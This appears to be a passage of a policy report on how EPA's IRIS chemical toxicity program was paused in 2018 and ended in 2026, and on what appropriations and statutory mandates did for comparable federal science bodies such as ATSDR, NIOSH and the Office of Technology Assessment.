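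The law did not block ORD's closing. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), mentions neither ORD nor IRIS in the part that funds EPA. It replaces the Senate's staffing floor for ORD with an instruction that EPA "maintain staffing levels" so that it can carry out its mission and legal duties. Because that instruction sets no number and names no office, EPA could move scientists to other offices, or decide that its duties required fewer of them, and still claim to have complied.

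The explanatory statement requires even less. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 Appropriations* (2026), the committees acknowledged EPA's reorganization plans and wrote that they expected its mission and all statutory obligations to continue. The House majority took credit for rejecting provisions that would have halted the administration's changes to staffing and organization in the House Appropriations Committee's summary, *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*.

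The statement also gave the earlier House and Senate reports the same weight as its own text, except where it or the law specifically said otherwise. A defender of ORD could therefore argue that the Senate's order to halt the closing still stood, and an opponent of IRIS could argue the same about the House's instruction not to use IRIS assessments. The first argument is weak because the committees had later discussed the reorganization without objecting to it. Neither instruction was legally binding.

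EPA notified Congress in February that it had eliminated ORD, and in April it ended the central role of IRIS. EPA acted against the Senate committee's instruction and largely in line with the House committee's, which also matched what EPA's own leaders wanted.

In the same law, Congress required EPA to spend at least $33 million on Energy Star, the label for efficient appliances, and set a minimum for the program that reviews chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A similar minimum for IRIS would have needed the agreement of a House majority that wanted to eliminate the program.

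### What money could protect

For fiscal 2027 the president requested $4.20 billion for EPA, less than half its 2026 funding. In testimony in April 2026, Zeldin (2026) defended the request as "a returned focus on what Congress has directed us to do". The House committee approved $7.04 billion in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). That summer the House and Senate passed separate stopgap bills to continue 2026 funding into December. None of these totals would do much for IRIS now, because EPA has decided not to run the program and a larger science budget can't restore it.

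Funding protected IRIS best in 2018 and 2019, when the administration wanted to shrink the program but still operated it. Congress could keep the staff employed until leaders with other views arrived, as some did in 2021, but funding gave it no control over whether EPA published assessments or used them. By 2026 EPA's leaders had moved from asking for less money to reorganizing the agency, and a lump sum for science gave them wide freedom to do so.

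A legal minimum for IRIS funding would have made it harder to close the program, and might have forced EPA to seek permission first. But it would not have guaranteed any assessments, since EPA's leaders had funded the program in 2018 while stopping its work.

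## How EPA moved, paused and ended IRIS

EPA's leaders could stop IRIS in 2018 without asking Congress because the program existed only by the agency's own decision. EPA had also staffed and moved it by internal decision. The moves solved practical problems, but they also changed who could hold an assessment back.

### From work groups to a central staff

For the first ten years, program offices drafted the assessments and the two work groups had to agree on them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), EPA completed more than 80 percent of the database's 560 or so assessments before 1995, or about 450 in a decade. IRIS never came close to that pace again. But the comparison makes the work groups look more productive than they were, because they wrote short summaries and had no routine outside peer review.

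EPA began replacing the groups in 1995 with a two-year pilot. As EPA describes it, staff wrote a full supporting document for each chemical, outside scientists reviewed it, and a standing group of senior scientists from the program and regional offices took over reaching agreement. In 1996 EPA moved the drafting into its science office, ORD. Fotouhi (2026) gives EPA's reasons in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, the memo that ended the program thirty years later: the agency wanted to get information into the database more efficiently, hear more from the public and carry out a new policy on peer review.

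Protecting the scientists from the regulators is not on that list. Fotouhi had no reason to stress it, but EPA's older history of the program doesn't mention it either. By January 2017, EPA was calling the location in ORD intentional and IRIS its "preferred source" of toxicity information. (The agency later changed the phrase to "an important source".)

IRIS still had few staff just after the move, and volunteers from other offices kept leading assessments until EPA began building a central team in 2003. Volunteers could manage a short summary, but a full review needed more people. IRIS officials later told GAO that about a dozen specialists, such as toxicologists and epidemiologists, worked on each assessment.

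Centralizing the work had drawbacks. The program offices now commented on the kind of drafts they had once written, and the head of ORD could delay any draft, as happened for almost two years with the dry-cleaning solvent tetrachloroethylene.

### The 2018 pause

Early in 2018 the program was doing unusually well. New managers had arrived the year before and brought in machine-learning software to sort studies. Contractors working by hand had needed more than 200 hours to screen and catalog 1,200 studies. With the software, the staff screened almost 5,500 articles in about 30 hours.

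The managers also began writing narrower assessments to fit what an office needed. The air office, for example, was using a 2008 California value for acrolein, an irritating liquid used as a pesticide. IRIS staff searched about 10,000 newer studies, concluded that California had relied on the right study, and drafted an updated value, all in about four months. From January to May 2018, the program met every internal deadline for its work on nine chemicals.

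In early June, EPA's leaders told IRIS officials that they could not release an assessment without a formal request from the current leadership of a program office. The rule also covered preliminary documents. Staff had finished a plan for assessing naphthalene on May 25, but ORD's leaders would not approve its release without such a request. EPA published the plan in July, then postponed the public meeting on it with one day's notice and gave no explanation or new date.

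At the administrator's request, IRIS officials sent the program offices a survey in August asking which of 20 assessments they still needed, and the head of each office had to sign the reply. According to the replies, which GAO obtained, the office responsible for waste sites wanted all 20, the children's health office 18 and the water office 15. The chemicals office wanted none and proposed nine others. The air office did not reply. As the replies came in, ORD's leaders barred IRIS from publishing any assessment documents.

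In late October, ORD's leaders asked the program offices again, this time orally at a meeting, and told them to name no more than three or four chemicals each. They did not explain the limit. IRIS officials found out only when people in other offices called them for advice.

IRIS was also losing its staff's time. In September, five of its roughly 30 people were spending 25 to 50 percent of their time helping the chemicals office with evaluations under the Toxic Substances Control Act. By October, 28 were doing so, which is equivalent to losing 7 to 14 full-time scientists.

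On December 4, EPA issued a list of 11 assessments that IRIS would work on, down from 22, and gave no reason for the cut. Two weeks later it published a list of 13, adding two that were already in peer review. Four assessments in the later stages were on neither list. One of these was formaldehyde, which had a draft ready for public comment.

EPA's leaders had a reasonable argument for checking demand, since a small staff should not spend years on assessments that nobody will use. But by mid-September three offices had confirmed demand for most of the list, and the leaders cut it anyway. Officials in almost all the program and regional offices that used IRIS told GAO that they looked there first for a toxicity value. Under the new rule, their requests counted only if the political appointees in charge of the program offices signed them.

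The ban on releases lasted about six months, but its effects lasted longer. TSCAblog's *GAO Reports that EPA's Process for Assessing and Controlling Toxic Chemicals* summarizes GAO's next review, from March 2021, which found that IRIS had not issued a completed assessment between August 2018 and December 2020. The chemicals office had borrowed IRIS scientists, but EPA still missed the initial legal deadlines for its first ten evaluations under the Toxic Substances Control Act.

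### Recovery after 2021

In June 2021, under a new administration, EPA revived three suspended assessments, including naphthalene. EPA's *IRIS Recent Additions*, a log of the program's releases, lists nine final assessments between August 2021 and January 2025. Eight of the nine chemicals had been on the December 2018 list, and the ninth was formaldehyde. The program could recover partly because IRIS staff had kept drafting what they could during the pause and Congress had kept paying them.

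Nine assessments in three and a half years is few for a database of more than 500 chemicals, but they included those of arsenic, formaldehyde and hexavalent chromium, which were among the ones that worried industry most. EPA published four of the nine in the six months before President Trump returned to office. It released the last two, on arsenic and the chemical PFHxS, on January 13, 2025, a week before the inauguration.

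PFHxS is one of the PFAS, a large family of man-made compounds often called "forever chemicals" because they barely break down. IRIS was assessing five of them. The dates in the table come from EPA's log, except for the completion of the PFNA report, which comes from ProPublica.

| Chemical | Draft for public comment | Outside reviewers' report | Final assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFBA | August 2021 | June 2022 | December 2022 |
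| PFHxA | February 2022 | August 2022 | April 2023 |
| PFDA | April 2023 | October 2023 | July 2024 |
| PFHxS | July 2023 | July 2024 | January 2025 |
| PFNA | March 2024 | September 2024 | Completed April 2025, unpublished |

Each of the first four assessments went from public draft to publication in 14 to 18 months. IRIS staff completed the PFNA report 13 months after its public draft, but EPA had still not published it when ProPublica reported on the program in May 2026. The last entry in EPA's log, from March 2025, is an updated list of assessments in progress.

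EPA's leaders could withhold the PFNA report without disputing its science or answering the outside reviewers. Posting an assessment online was the last step in the procedure, and no law set a deadline for it. Regulators who want a value for PFNA can use the 2024 draft, but a company could fairly object that EPA never adopted it.

### Closing the science office

ORD's staff learned in March 2025 that EPA might close their office. Kris Thayer, who had run IRIS since 2017, left the agency in May. In July, EPA administrator Zeldin announced that he would eliminate ORD. Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA's Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal* reports that the elimination and earlier departures would cut EPA's workforce by 23 percent, to 12,448, its lowest level since fiscal year 1986.

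It is hard to tell how much the dispute over IRIS influenced the decision. The industry groups that wrote to Zeldin that January had asked him to stop regulators from relying on IRIS, not to close the whole science office. ORD also did much other work, including the studies of ozone and soot that the Clean Air Act requires. EPA did not need to close all of it to get rid of a few dozen toxicologists, so a general wish to shrink the agency probably mattered more. EPA did not respond when Inside Climate News asked whether IRIS had played a part.

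But the terms of the closure were bad for IRIS. Zeldin said scientific work would move to the program offices to serve "statutory obligations and mission essential functions". No law mentioned IRIS, whereas ozone studies had a legal basis.

EPA began the reorganization on September 22, 2025. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026) explains that EPA moved ORD's scientists to other offices and some of its functions to a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions. Political appointees supervise the new office, which is part of the administrator's office. EPA still described IRIS as part of ORD on a web page last updated on October 1, 2025.

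EPA reassigned most of the IRIS scientists over the following months, leaving hardly anyone to maintain the database. The American Chemistry Council wanted EPA to go further. Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026) quotes its president, Chris Jahn, telling a conference in February, "It's time to eliminate IRIS once and for all." The existing values still influenced regulation because regulators were used to relying on them.

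### The memo of April 27, 2026

Fotouhi, EPA's deputy administrator, removed much of that force in a six-page memo to the agency's senior officials. From then on, each program office would carry out all four steps of risk assessment for its own rules, including the two that had belonged to IRIS. He told the offices to ask, when reviewing their past uses of IRIS values, whether each value suited its purpose and represented the best available science, but he set no deadline for these reviews.

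Targ and colleagues point out that the memo contains no new toxicity values and no new method for deriving them. They expect companies in the middle of cleanups or permit negotiations to ask which numbers now apply. The old assessments remain online under a disclaimer. Fotouhi also promised that information from unfinished assessments would "continue to be available to the public", but that promise does not clearly cover the PFNA report, which EPA had never made available. Each program office may decide how to publish its future toxicity findings.

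The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) announced the closure under the title *In NAM-Supported Move, EPA Closes Chemical Risk Assessment Office*.

### Fitting the science to the law

Apart from his scientific criticisms, Fotouhi mainly argues that EPA's laws require answers to different questions. Assessors have to decide which group of people to worry about most and how large a safety margin to allow, and he thinks these choices should depend on the law the office is carrying out. For example, a safe dose that IRIS derived to protect infants would suit a drinking water standard, but an office evaluating a solvent handled only by factory workers would have to undo part of the calculation. Fotouhi adds that the pesticides program already does its own complete assessments, using studies that its regulations require.

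The Red Book supports him up to a point, since it accepted that assessors make policy choices. But many of IRIS's judgments did not depend on which law applied. How likely arsenic is to cause cancer, for example, does not depend on whether the water office or the air office studies it. A program office could start from a common finding about the hazard and state openly where its law calls for a different safety margin. IRIS had already begun to tailor the scope of its work to each office's needs, though IRIS itself still decided how cautious to be.

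Fotouhi also reports complaints from the program offices that their staff had little or no part in developing IRIS assessments, and that reconciling the results with their own legal requirements took time and delayed some rules. He gives no example of a delayed rule. In 2018, by contrast, officials in several program and regional offices told GAO that they preferred IRIS assessments to those of other agencies, despite the wait. They also welcomed the program's monthly calls and the chance to comment on early plans. The chemicals office had little use for IRIS values and had asked for none of the 20 assessments in the survey, so the two accounts may come from different offices. Commenting on someone else's draft also gives an office less control than it had before 1996.

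His remaining point, that Congress never authorized IRIS, is true. It explains why he could end the program with a memo, but it doesn't show that he should have. The Congressional Research Service traces the program to general research provisions in the environmental laws, and Congress funded it every year. Fotouhi does not claim that EPA acted unlawfully by running it.

### The case for a separate program

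H. Christopher Frey, who ran ORD under President Biden, told Inside Climate News that companies fight "a proxy war over the policy by attacking the science". On this view, the people who calculate a chemical's toxicity should not work for the official who must defend the cost of regulating it. Justin Chen, president of the main EPA employees' union, made a similar point about ORD, which kept researchers at some distance from the agency's political, enforcement and regulatory staff.

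The Environmental Defense Fund's *"Sound Science" and dropping IRIS raise serious health risks* calls the chemicals office's 2025 revision of the formaldehyde values a preview of the new system. The group also expects the work to suffer once EPA splits up its specialists. That worry is credible because dividing 30 scientists evenly among the four program offices would give each office seven or eight, and a single IRIS assessment took about a dozen.

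Ending IRIS also revives concerns about inconsistent assessments. In Environmental Protection Network's *Former EPA Officials Warn EPA Directive Will Leave Communities Less Protected* (2026), the former officials object to losing a central source of assessments. Goldhaber, who is not one of the program's defenders, thinks in *Adios, IRIS* that EPA may gain flexibility and more current science, but warns that the agency could recreate the inconsistency that led it to start IRIS. Fotouhi responds that the new applied science office will help the program offices work together, but he does not require them to agree on a value or explain who decides if the air and water offices reach different ones.

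Separating IRIS from the program offices did not protect it from EPA's leaders. The heads of ORD and of the program offices all answered to the same administrator, who could stop the program in 2018 and break it up in 2025. Separation did provide published values that the regulators had not written. When EPA wanted to treat formaldehyde and ethylene oxide as less dangerous, it had to explain in public why it was departing from the IRIS values. A program office that sets its own values can be cautious or lenient from the start, and outsiders will have no earlier EPA figure to compare them with.

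### What has followed

States now have to choose between keeping standards based on IRIS and deriving their own values. California chose to derive its own for two air pollutants, ethylene oxide and acrolein. Its Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment released draft values on May 14, 2026, less than three weeks after the memo. Borst (2026), in *Calif. steps up chemical reviews amid EPA program demise*, reports that Thayer now runs that office. She described its cancer value for ethylene oxide as very similar to the one IRIS published in 2016, and said this was perhaps unsurprising given the rigorous review of IRIS assessments. The similarity gives some support to the 2016 value but is hardly an independent check, because Thayer had led the program that produced it.

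Other states have defended the federal rules that used IRIS values. Bloomberg Law's *Democrat-Led States Ask EPA to Keep Biden's Ethylene Oxide Rule* reports that fourteen states and the District of Columbia joined a letter opposing EPA's plan to loosen the rule. They argue that the Clean Air Act allows the agency to revise an obsolete risk review, and that ignoring the evidence of the gas's greater toxicity would have been arbitrary. Targ and colleagues suggest that a company operating in several states may follow the strictest standard, which would give a state like California influence well beyond its borders.

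EPA has meanwhile stopped publishing some of the results that depend on toxicity values. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency left cancer risk estimates out of its latest national air pollution data, after releasing them for more than two decades. Nothing public ties the omission to Fotouhi's memo. EPA still publishes the raw pollution figures, but people who live near a plant now have to find a toxicity value and do the multiplication themselves to estimate their risk. In 2023 the Union of Concerned Scientists used EPA's estimates to map 23 sterilization plants that the agency had linked to elevated cancer risks, and pressed the government for the stricter rule that EPA now wants to loosen.

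## What happened to comparable federal programs

Congress never created IRIS, but it created some other federal bodies that study hazards, or at least ordered part of their work. EPA's chemical offices also collect fees from the companies they review. All of these programs came under political pressure, so their histories give some idea of how well a law or fee income protects a program.

### The waste-site agency and the PFAS profile

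The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), which Congress created in the Superfund law of 1980, produces toxicological profiles that closely resemble IRIS assessments. In 1986 Congress ordered it to profile the substances most often found at the country's worst waste sites and to revise each profile at least every three years. A profile summarizes how a substance harms people and usually includes minimal risk levels, which are much like EPA's reference doses but can also apply to shorter periods. ATSDR is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also heads it.

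Health officials compare these levels with local exposures to decide whether a site needs a closer look, but nobody is required to use them. EPA's guidance for Superfund sites put the levels in the last of three tiers, with IRIS values in the first.

The agency's worst political fight was over PFAS, the "forever chemicals". In 2016, EPA had set a reference dose of 20 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day for the two best-known ones, PFOA and PFOS. ATSDR's draft profile put the safe dose at 3 nanograms for PFOA and 2 for PFOS. EPA was then advising communities to keep the two chemicals below 70 parts per trillion in drinking water. Lowering that level in proportion to the doses would have brought it to about 10 parts per trillion for PFOA and 7 for PFOS. The Defense Department had as much reason to worry as it had with trichloroethylene, because the military had used firefighting foam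 containing PFAS at bases across the country.

In January 2018 a White House official warned in an email that the numbers would be a public relations nightmare for EPA and the Pentagon. ATSDR did not publish the draft profile. The Union of Concerned Scientists obtained the email through a public records request, Politico reported on it in May, and members of Congress from both parties demanded the profile. ATSDR released it on June 20.

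The Superfund law did not prevent this delay, but it may have helped end it, because members of Congress could point out that they had ordered the profiles. The delay was also short compared with the rest of the work. ATSDR published its first draft on PFAS in 2009 and finished the profile in 2021, so the three-year schedule had little effect. The final version kept the disputed levels for PFOA and PFOS and included one for PFNA, whose completed IRIS report EPA never published.

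ATSDR formally survived the reorganizations of 2025. HHS planned to merge it and several other agencies into a new Administration for a Healthy America, but Congress gave the new body no money for 2026 (AIHA, 2026). The administration repeated its request for 2027, and Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*, expected Congress to refuse again. The House Appropriations Committee's bill does not follow the plan, according to NACCHO's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026).

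ATSDR's appropriation for fiscal 2026 was $79.8 million (OMB, 2026). In a letter published by the Endocrine Society (2026), 42 health organizations asked Congress to raise this to at least $100 million. They wrote that the agency had answered more than 700 requests for help in fiscal 2025 and evaluated the risks to over 200,000 people in a year. These counts come from the agency's supporters and cover local investigations, not toxicological profiles.

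It is harder to tell how many scientists ATSDR has left. *Trump admin guts CDC's climate and environment offices* (Wittenberg and Borst, 2025) reported deep layoffs in the CDC's environmental health divisions in April 2025. A union analysis in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) found that the CDC had since hired about one person for every six it lost. The union counted roughly 50 "zombie" programs at the CDC, which Congress had fully funded but which had few people to do the work. The analysis covers the CDC as a whole and may not reflect conditions at ATSDR.

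### The cancer list that Congress ordered

Like IRIS, the National Toxicology Program began by administrative decision. The federal health secretary set it up in 1978 to coordinate toxicity testing among several agencies. But in the same year Congress required the secretary by law to publish a regular list of substances that cause cancer, and the program has prepared that list, the Report on Carcinogens, ever since. Most of the program's money comes from the budget of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, and the two share a director, Kyle Walsh (Walsh 2026, *Report to the National Advisory Environmental Health Sciences Council*).

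The report sorts substances into those "known to be human carcinogens" and those "reasonably anticipated" to be. It covers only hazard identification, so it contains no unit risks or safe doses, and it sets no limits on the use of a chemical. Companies still care about it because federal workplace rules require manufacturers to state on a chemical's safety data sheet whether the report lists it, and customers read those sheets.

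In June 2011 the twelfth edition moved formaldehyde up to the "known" category and listed styrene, which manufacturers use in polystyrene and fiberglass boats, as reasonably anticipated to cause cancer. A styrene trade group sued immediately and lost in 2013. Industry had more success in Congress, which directed HHS to have the National Academies review both listings. Congress did this while passing the 2012 spending law, which also led to the outside review of arsenic at IRIS.

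The Academies' committees reported in 2014 and upheld both. The formaldehyde committee found enough evidence that the chemical causes myeloid leukemia and cancers of the nose and throat. Three years earlier, another Academies committee had told EPA that its IRIS draft did not show that formaldehyde causes leukemia.

The 2011 committee judged only EPA's draft, so its result conflicts less with the 2014 result than it seems to. HHS asked the 2014 committees to review the program's work and also to assess the evidence themselves, so each had to reach its own conclusion. That made the 2014 formaldehyde review much harder for opponents to use. They could still quote its criticisms, but they then had to answer the committee's agreement that formaldehyde causes cancer.

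The listings stayed, but the report has fallen behind schedule. The law calls for an edition every two years, but after 2011 editions came out in 2014, 2016 and 2021.

The National Toxicology Program announced another change in 2026, a new arrangement with its partner agencies (*NTP Reimagined Partnership*, 2026). It explained that toxicology had become more complicated since the program's founding, partly because people are exposed to many substances at once over a lifetime. That April, Patisaul's presentation to the National Academies, *Report on Carcinogens Handbook* (2026), described an updated manual for deciding which substances to list in the Report on Carcinogens.

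The Academies were examining the report for a second time. Bloomberg Law's *Academies to Probe Federal Report on Cancer-Causing Substances* (2026) describes a review of how rigorous the listing process is and how useful the report is. According to Bergeson's *NASEM Will Hold Webinar on New Report Reviewing Methods in NTP’s Report* (2026), the committee planned to present its findings on the handbook's methods on December 16. In 27unihted's *Former NIH staff on how political interference hobbled America's premiere environmental health*, former staff of the National Institutes of Health credit the report with informing regulation in the United States and abroad. An unfavorable review could weaken the report, but HHS would still have to publish it unless Congress changed the law.

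### Layoffs and reinstatement at the workplace institute

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which ran the study of sterilizer workers behind the ethylene oxide value, came much closer to closing. Congress created it in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, along with a separate regulator in the Labor Department, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). NIOSH does research and recommends exposure limits, and OSHA decides whether to turn them into rules. OSHA depends heavily on the institute's science, as Bernard Fontaine wrote in Occupational Health & Safety's *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (2026).

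Some of the institute's other work is harder to do without. Employers whose workers need respirators must generally buy models that NIOSH has certified, and its laboratory is the only one in the country authorized to certify them. The institute also screens coal miners for black lung disease under mine safety law.

In April 2025 HHS moved to lay off about 850 of NIOSH's 1,000 employees, according to *NIOSH Is Restored, Yet Uncertainty Clouds Agency's Future*, published by LHSFNA, a health and safety fund linked to the construction laborers' union. The cuts would have ended most of NIOSH's research on toxic chemicals. Staff interviewed for NPR's *Trump cuts demolish agency focused on toxic chemicals and workplace hazards* stressed the agency's role in studying carcinogens, which Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had said concerned him too.

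The programs for miners and respirator users recovered first. Coal miners and firefighters complained, and some Republicans took their side. On May 14 Kennedy told Congress that 328 employees were back. The American Society of Safety Professionals' *NIOSH reinstatements a critical step forward for worker safety* reports that many of them worked on black lung screening or respirator testing. It also describes a preliminary injunction by federal judge Irene Berger, which ordered HHS to bring back staff and continue the health surveillance that mine safety law requires. John Howard, the institute's director, reminded his staff that others had not been reinstated and said he hoped to "continue to make the case for reinstating everyone" (Michigan Public, 2025).

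The rest waited until January 2026, most of them on paid leave while lawsuits continued. Meanwhile, the administration asked Congress to cut the institute's funding by 80 percent. In early January, HHS called some workers back, then told them days later that their dismissal was permanent. In mid-January, it revoked all the layoffs. The notice, quoted by Healthcare Dive, told employees that they "remain employed" in their positions of record. AIHA, which had organized a letter-writing campaign to save the institute, called the reversal stunning.

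Congress followed with $366.8 million for fiscal 2026, slightly more than the $362.8 million of the year before. The president had requested $73 million.

LHSFNA thinks the law may have saved NIOSH, because a court would probably have found it illegal to abandon work that Congress had required. It also credits union protests, news coverage and pressure from both parties, and admits that nobody outside HHS knows why the department reversed the layoffs. Berger's order is the best evidence for the legal explanation, but it rested on a specific duty to miners. The toxicologists had a general research mandate, and no comparable group had a legal claim to their work. The order did not restore their jobs, which they got back only when HHS dropped the layoffs altogether.

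The institute also lost nine months, during which some employees retired, moved away or found other jobs. Interrupted studies of workers' health are hard to resume. Micah Niemeier-Walsh, a NIOSH employee and union officer, expected rebuilding to take a long time.

### The EPA offices that companies cannot avoid

EPA's pesticide and industrial chemical offices answer to the same administrator who dismantled IRIS. Unlike IRIS, they make decisions that companies legally need before they can sell their products. Under a federal pesticide law that dates from 1947, a manufacturer must submit safety studies and get EPA to register a pesticide before selling it. EPA must then review each registration at least every 15 years. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to notify EPA before it makes a new industrial chemical. Until Congress amended the act in 2016, the company could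 start production if EPA had not acted within 90 days. Now it must wait for EPA to decide whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk.

Companies pay fees for EPA's reviews of pesticides and industrial chemicals, on top of what Congress appropriates. Both sets of fees are temporary. Congress last renewed the pesticide fees in December 2022, through 2027, and the 2016 amendments authorized EPA to charge the industrial chemical fees for ten years.

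The offices often miss their deadlines. EPA completed 1,163 reviews of new chemicals between 2017 and 2022 and typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10 percent of the time, according to Bergeson and Hutton (2025), in *GAO’s Updated High-Risk List Still Includes EPA’s Process*. GAO found that between 53 and 90 percent of the reviews took 181 days or more. If EPA misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee and still make the decision.

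The main reason is a shortage of staff. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) estimates that the 2016 amendments increased the work on new chemicals about fivefold, and finds that staffing has not kept pace. The inspector general also described the pesticide office as lagging, with 799 cases due for review by the end of September 2026.

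At IRIS, a delay usually helped the chemical's makers, because the old value stayed in force or there was none, but a delay in reviewing a new chemical keeps it off the market. In GAO's *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed* (2025), manufacturers complain that slow reviews have damaged their relations with customers and kept them out of markets. GAO adds that delays could favor older chemicals over new ones that might be safer. Industry therefore wants the offices that review new chemicals to have enough staff. In May 2025, while preparing to close its science office, EPA announced it would add more than 130 scientists and other specialists to the chemicals and pesticides offices to reduce their backlogs.

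But companies want approvals, not necessarily careful assessments. In 2021 several EPA scientists who reviewed new chemicals alleged that managers had pressed them to play down hazards. The inspector general concluded in 2024 that managers had retaliated against three of them. The chemicals office also proposed to stop using the IRIS values for formaldehyde. Steady demand from companies has kept these offices open and busy without making their scientists independent.

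GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), sent to Zeldin that June, still listed EPA's handling of chemical risks as a high-risk area, as GAO had since 2009. GAO wanted attention to staffing, budgets, planning and monitoring. It had stopped rating IRIS separately in 2025.

### An office that lost its money but kept its law

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology. Its work included a 1987 report on how agencies identify and regulate carcinogens, but it did not test chemicals or judge individual products. It belongs in the comparison because Congress closed it without changing the law that created it.

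Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment with the Technology Assessment Act of 1972. To keep either party from controlling it, the act put it under a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Committees requested studies, and the staff brought in outside experts and set out policy options without recommending one. In a little over two decades the office published about 750 reports, which nobody was required to act on or to read before voting.

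Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment complained that its reports took too long, often a year or more, and that other congressional agencies could do the same work. Some Republicans also considered the office biased, especially after it questioned President Reagan's plans for missile defense in the 1980s. When Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, they promised to cut Congress's own spending first. The office cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 percent of the legislative budget, and had few voters to defend it. The House voted to keep it open with money from the Library of Congress, but the final spending bill provided only enough to shut it down, and it closed in September 1995.

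Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law, with a board, a director's post and a list of duties, but it has no staff. This has made it easier to propose a revival, since supporters need only an appropriation. In 2019 a House committee approved $6 million to restart the office, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. GAO began doing its own technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated team for them in 2019.

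The law therefore did not protect the office from Congress, which had passed it. In NIOSH's case, the threat came from the administration, which tried to remove the institute's staff in 2025 while Congress kept funding it.

### The programs side by side

The table compares these bodies with IRIS as of December 2026. "Required use" covers only legal requirements, so it leaves out regulators who relied on IRIS values out of habit or to follow agency guidance.

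| Body | Legal basis | Funding | Required use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | EPA decision, 1985 | Share of EPA's science account, with no legal minimum | None | EPA ended its central role; old values remain online |
| ATSDR | Superfund laws of 1980 and 1986 | Its own appropriation, $79.8 million in 2026 | None | Still operating; Congress did not fund a planned merger |
| National Toxicology Program | Departmental decision, 1978; a law of the same year requires its Report on Carcinogens | Mostly the budget of its parent institute | Manufacturers must disclose a listing on safety data sheets | Still operating; reorganizing, with its listing methods under outside review |
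| NIOSH | Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, plus duties under mine safety law | Its own appropriation, $366.8 million in 2026 | Certified respirators and miners' screening; exposure limits are advisory | Layoffs revoked after nine months; rebuilding |
| EPA pesticide and industrial chemical offices | Pesticide law of 1947; Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 | Appropriations and company fees that need periodic renewal | Companies need a decision before selling a pesticide or making a new chemical | Still operating; behind on legal deadlines |
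| Office of Technology Assessment | Technology Assessment Act of 1972 | Its own appropriation until 1995, none since | None | Closed in 1995; its law remains in force |

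## Which institutional features went with durability

Of the six bodies compared so far, the Office of Technology Assessment has closed and IRIS has lost its central role. American government agencies end fairly often, and political scientists have studied why.

### How often agencies end

Herbert Kaufman made the first serious count in 1976. He compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of the earlier group, about 15 percent, had disappeared. Kaufman admitted that his method favored survivors. An agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943, for example, would be on neither list.

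Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following 426 agencies established after 1945 from their creation to the end of 1997. By then 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59 percent, but Lewis's article gives 62.

Lewis then estimated what affected an agency's risk of ending in a given year, if it had lasted that long. Agencies that Congress created by law had about half the risk of those that the executive branch set up on its own. The risk rose by about two-thirds under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress, and more than tripled when control of both had passed from one party to the other since the agency's creation.

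In this study, Lewis counts an agency as ended if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change. A new name alone does not count, nor does moving a whole agency elsewhere. Lewis left out research institutions and anything too small for the government's official manual, so IRIS would not be in the data. Because IRIS began under President Reagan, his measure of politics would also wrongly class President Trump as friendly to the program and President Biden as unfriendly. The finding on unified government fits IRIS only partly. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2025, but they also held them in early 2018, when Congress refused to cut the program's budget.

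In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) asked when in its life an agency is most at risk of being closed. They theorized that politicians cannot tell at first whether a new agency is good. Failures are rare and a single one may be bad luck, so politicians wait until enough have accumulated before they close the bad agencies. They have reason to trust most of the agencies that remain. The risk of closure should therefore start low, rise and then fall.

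In data on 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended, the risk of termination peaked about five years after an agency's creation, or as late as year 12 by some estimates. If AI institutes follow the same pattern, those founded in 2023 would now be in their riskiest years. Budget deficits lowered the risk, even though politicians usually justify closing an agency as a way to save money. Closing one costs money at first, and another agency normally takes over its duties.

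The learning theory fits IRIS poorly. The program was 40 years old when EPA broke it up, and the National Academies had praised its reforms seven years earlier.

Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied 63 bodies that the federal government set up between 1933 and 1936, during the New Deal. Sixteen still existed in 2007. Those that Congress created by law lasted 36.9 years on average, compared with 22.8 for the others. Bodies outside any existing agency lasted an average of 35.9 years, compared with 22.8 for those inside one. These are simple averages that combine permanent regulators with Depression relief agencies that lasted only about eight years. A Democratic president and Congress carried out 83 percent of the closures, which complicates the idea that agencies are closed mainly by the other party. Boin and colleagues conclude that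 a body's founding features matter, but their effects change over its life.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied individual programs, which are closer to what IRIS was than whole agencies are. They traced domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003 and found that endings and restructurings were common. In their account, Congress is most likely to cut, transform or end a program when its party makeup differs greatly from that of the Congress that enacted the program. But no Congress enacted IRIS, and the executive branch ended it.

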